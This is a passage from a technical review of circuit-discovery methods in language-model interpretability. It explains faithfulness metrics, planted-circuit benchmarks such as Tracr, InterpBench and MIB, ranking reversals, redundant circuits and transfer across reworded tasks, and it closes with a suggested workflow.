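Logit differences vary in size between tasks and models, so most recent work uses a normalised measure:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's average score on the task metric, b is the full model's average score on the clean prompts, and b′ is the full model's average score on the corrupted prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the clean prompts and the circuit has 2.8. If the corrupted prompts replace the repeated name with a third name, the two original names become about equally likely and b′ is close to 0, so faithfulness is about 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If the corrupted prompts reverse the answer, b′ is −3.5 and the same circuit scores 6.3/7, or 0.9. Faithfulness scores from papers that use different corrupted prompts therefore aren't comparable.

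An average can also hide large errors. A circuit with a logit difference of 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half averages 3.5 and gets a perfect faithfulness of 1, although it doesn't match the model on any prompt. KL divergence avoids this problem because it measures the distance on each prompt before averaging.

Researchers must also choose which edges stay clean during the test. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and found that it raised circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A method meant to find edges should pass the stricter test, in which only the selected edges stay clean.

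A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may not depend on it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add a removal test that corrupts the circuit and recomputes the rest of the model. Their "kill" score is the resulting drop in the task metric divided by the drop from corrupting every candidate component. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.4 with the circuit corrupted and to 0 with everything corrupted, kill is 2.1/3.5, or 0.6. A circuit that keeps one of two redundant edges has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0.

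Removing a circuit can also do damage because the circuit contains parts that every task needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks and call the result "net". A circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.7 on the others would have a net score of 0.2.

### How researchers plant a circuit

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a program into a transformer. The program is written in a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream and calculates the weights without training, so the circuit is known from the program. In the model compiled from the earlier letter-x program, an MLP marks each position with 1 if its token is x and 0 if not, and a later attention head averages the marks up to the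 current position.

Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones, so success on Tracr may not carry over to trained models. Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to plant known circuits in trained weights. They assign each variable in a program to a component in a new transformer. During training, they replace that component's activation with its value from another input, make the same change to the program's variable, and adjust the weights until the two outputs agree. They also patch components outside the circuit and penalise any effect on the output.

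InterpBench uses activation patching as a training signal. This gives the circuit a causal meaning, but it also produces unusually tidy models. Language models, by contrast, have backup heads and components shared between tasks. InterpBench's circuits are also often tiny, so even an empty graph can have a low SHD, and CircuitLasso's SHD looked worse after that comparison.

Planted circuits can also serve as training data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a graph-learning model on networks with known circuits and tests whether the model can identify the circuit edges in new networks. This approach resembles the amortised methods that did well in Velev and Lessmann's comparison of causal discovery methods. The paper presents its results as preliminary and leaves larger, real-world models to future work.

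### What MIB measures

*MIB* tests faithfulness on four real models and recovery of one planted indirect-object circuit. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It tests a model on a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on it. The private test set for indirect objects contains names that don't appear in the public data.

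The first column of numbers below gives the area under the ROC curve for the planted circuit, where higher is better. The other columns give CMD, the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, where lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2, indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B, indirect objects | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
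| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| UGS (learned masks) | 0.74 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG on activations is the version by Marks and colleagues. The information flow routes method uses no interventions and keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input.

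*MIB* concludes that ordinary EAP-IG does best on average across CMD and CPR, with its activation version, EAP and UGS close behind. Scoring whole components does badly, mainly because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges. The replacement value matters about as much as the choice of method. Using average activations instead of corrupted ones in EAP's search worsened its CMD for GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29.

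The methods rank differently on the planted circuit. The information flow routes method ties with EAP-IG there, although the circuits it finds are far less faithful than EAP-IG's in GPT-2 and worse than random ones in Llama. One artificial model isn't enough to determine which test is right. Even at the best score, 0.81, an average circuit edge ranks below 19% of the edges outside the circuit, which means 1,900 false positives rank above it in a graph with 10,000 such edges.

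CMD also gives most of its weight to large circuits. *MIB* tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the interval from 50% to 100% gets half the weight. If every circuit up to half the model is useless, CMD is about 0.75, which is the score for random circuits. If circuits are useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5%, CMD is only 0.034. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, so a method could score close to 0.03 without finding any working circuit small enough that people could hope to interpret it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make a similar objection and use a logarithmic scale for circuit size.

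The ranking can reverse when circuits are small. On a copying task in the larger Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. They attribute the difference to EAP-IG keeping the highest-scoring edges even when those edges don't connect. *MIB* doesn't include ACDC, and it can use a greedy search that avoids many of these failures.

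Later entries to the benchmark combined gradients with learned masks. Mondorf and colleagues used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning. According to Arad and colleagues, this raised CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task from 1.85 for EAP-IG alone to 2.37, but CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging the result with the scores of three gradient methods lowered CMD on Qwen's multiple-choice task from 0.08 to 0.04. The comparison doesn't include Edge Pruning with ordinary starting values, so it doesn't show how much the gradient scores helped.

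Vaidyanathan and colleagues learn the masks in the opposite direction, using a method called JuntaLearner that searches for sets of attention heads whose corruption does the most damage. It draws the sets with Gumbel noise and passes gradients through the draw with a straight-through estimator, as DCDI does for causal edges. The sets start large and shrink during training, so the method may find heads that matter only together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report better kill and net scores than EAP-IG on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, though kill is close to what JuntaLearner optimises.

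### When the score favours the worse circuit

Methods use faithfulness both to search for circuits and to choose between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how reliable that choice is. They used four tasks with circuits found by hand in pretrained language models (indirect objects, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms) and ten InterpBench models. On each task they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing 30 times, with 100 prompts per run, and cut every circuit to the size of the known one.

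They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method by their KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, and by how often each circuit gave the model's own answer, or a valid year for Greater-Than, on 100 different prompts. For the four language-model tasks, the table shows how often the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on answers. The columns differ in what replaced the missing edges when measuring KL. The answer test always used activations from other prompts.

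| Method | Other prompts | Average activations | Zeros | Average loss with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Learned masks | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The 13% to 24% in the first column overstates the problem. With 100 test prompts, one point of accuracy is a single prompt, so many of these reversals involve circuits of nearly equal quality. The less accurate circuit may even describe the model better. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 gets the answer wrong but has a KL divergence below 0.001, while a circuit that gives 0.90 and 0.10 gets it right with a divergence of 0.49.

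The other replacement values caused more serious errors. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without any discovery method, by randomly swapping edges of the known circuits for others. On Greater-Than, the share of reversed pairs rose from 4.4% with activations from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros, and the favoured circuit gave valid answers 25.5 points less often on average. Part of this is expected, because the two measures then use different replacement values. Even so, a researcher who evaluates with zeros could choose almost the opposite circuit from one who evaluates with corrupted activations.

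Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the altered inputs that a circuit receives when the rest of the model is replaced. They tested this on 100 reversed pairs by restoring some of the full model's signals, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 cases, some combination corrected the ranking on both validation and test prompts, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of missing inputs was enough. The result supports their explanation, but the 96% is hard to judge without knowing how often the same search would overturn correct rankings, which it might also do in many cases.

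Their results also weaken the case for using hand-found circuits as a standard. The hand-found docstring circuit, with 24 edges, matched the model's answer on only 34% of the test prompts. ACDC's circuits of the same size averaged 36%, and learned masks averaged 37%.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked deliberately for different circuits that do the same job. They used DiscoGP's learned edge masks, found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, and then repeated the search with a penalty on every edge that the first circuit contained. They replaced missing edges with zeros throughout. (They call a circuit that works under this condition a sheaf.)

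The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Both circuits chose the right name over the wrong one on every prompt. Chen and colleagues later found 20 such circuits, as well as one with only three edges. They could still find good circuits when they excluded any one of those three edges.

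Their own removal test casts doubt on their conclusion that the model normally has many separate mechanisms for the task. With the first circuit removed, the model chose the right name 46% of the time, which is about chance, even though it still contained over 90% of the second circuit. If the second circuit were a working alternative inside the intact model, accuracy should have stayed high, unless the 96 shared edges are essential. The second circuit may work only when almost everything else is zero, which never happens in normal use. The search also trains the remainder to fail, which favours circuits with this property. The experiment does show that accuracy, sparsity and failure on removal don't together identify a single circuit.

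Makou and colleagues found different circuits for the same task, although they weren't looking for them. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three fresh datasets for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits in total.

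In the largest model, circuits for rare and common tokens differed mostly because rerunning the search changed the circuit. Two circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for two from the same band. Edges found in only one band also helped on the others. Adding them to the edges common to all bands improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

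The edges shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, but the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules. They caution that comparing edges between whole components can't reveal differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

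### Circuits that fail on a reworded task

Conversely, one circuit can cover several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* ran EAP-IG on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit found on arithmetic alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found on boxes alone had 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, and a reader could not tell from these scores that it was two circuits joined together. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the box one, and 2% in neither.

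The same paper then made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, subject matter or complexity (for example, three people instead of two), while keeping the rule for the right answer. For each variant, it used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the edges, then tested the circuit on another 200 prompts. A circuit failed to transfer to another variant if it was less faithful there than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

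| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs of variants across three models, fewer than a third transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 on the question about the eighth object. A one-way failure can mean that one circuit contains the other plus something extra, so the seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Median edge overlap was lowest for these seven (0.45), but it was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55).

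These results don't conflict with those of Makou and colleagues. Changing the frequency of tokens doesn't change the copying procedure, but asking for the eighth object instead of the first may. A circuit found on one template is evidence about that template, but the failures show that a claim about the whole task needs tests on other templates.

### Equivalence classes and where the ambiguity comes from

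Causal discovery has a precise account of what data can't determine. Two acyclic graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where two unconnected variables both point to a third. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and GES searches over these classes.

The class that contains X → Y → Z also contains X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. The collider X → Y ← Z is the only member of its class. One experiment can distinguish the three members of the first class. If a researcher sets Y at random and only Z responds, the graph is X → Y → Z. If only X responds, the graph is X ← Y ← Z, and if both respond, Y is their common cause.

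Makou and colleagues borrow the term when they write that ACDC draws from an equivalence class of valid circuits. Such a class differs from a Markov class, which contains one true graph and whose members all have the same connections. The members of a circuit class are different subsets of the transformer's known graph. They may share few edges, and none of them has to be the true circuit.

Redundancy also creates ambiguity, because several subsets of edges can produce the same output. The choice between replacing missing edges with zeros, averages or corrupted values changes which subsets work. KL divergence, logit difference and accuracy can each favour a different circuit. More prompts reduce the noise in the scores but don't remove these sources of ambiguity.

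A better choice of intervention can resolve some cases of redundancy. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched groups of heads in GPT-2, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the primary ones only 0.14, because the backups take over when the primary heads fail. They then repeated the patches while holding varying sets of later heads at their normal values, so that those heads couldn't compensate. The primary heads' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60, which identifies the heads that produce the answer in a normal run. This method wouldn't help if two routes were always fully active, because the one held at its normal value would still produce the answer. Finding those routes would require patching both together.

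A single graph with some undirected edges, like the one GES returns, can summarise a Markov class. The nearest equivalent for circuits is to keep the edges that appear in most runs, as Makou and colleagues did. This works when the runs have many edges in common. But if two edges are redundant and the search picks one at random, neither might appear in most runs, and Chen and colleagues' circuits have almost no common edges to keep.

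### A practical order of work

These results suggest the following procedure for a new behaviour:

1. Choose the metric, the corrupted prompts and the replacement values before searching, and set some prompts aside for testing.
2. Score every edge with EAP-IG. Repeat this on several samples of prompts, or with several random seeds if the method has them.
3. Patch the leading edges exactly, along with a random sample of the rejected ones.
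4. Build the circuit and measure its faithfulness and its removal effect on the held-out prompts. Keep only the selected edges clean, and use both KL divergence and the task metric.
5. Test the circuit on reworded prompts, search again on those prompts, and test the new circuits on the original ones.
6. Report the same measures for an empty circuit and for random circuits of the same size.

Suppose a researcher patches the top 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small and a sample of 300 from the 31,491 rejected edges. If none of the 300 has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected edges do. But 1% is still about 315 edges, enough to make up a whole circuit. Lowering that limit to 30 edges takes a sample of about 3,150. Kramár and colleagues' random subsets are a useful addition to this check.

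When repeated searches give different circuits, the next step is to run each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. If they all transfer, the differences probably come from the search, and the edges that most runs share are a reasonable summary. If they don't, the dataset may mix several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* suggests grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching, then treating the groups as hypotheses to test the same way.

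An empty circuit has a normalised faithfulness of 0 by definition, but comparing its KL divergence with the recovered circuit's shows how much of the distance to the full model the recovered circuit has closed. All 75 of Makou and colleagues' circuits did better than 100 random ones of equal size, but random circuits are easy to beat because a few hundred edges drawn at random from a large graph rarely form a complete path from input to output. Replacing part of the circuit with other edges, as Geng and colleagues did, gives a harder comparison. If a circuit with half its edges replaced does nearly as well, the test gives little reason to believe that the edges that were replaced were right.
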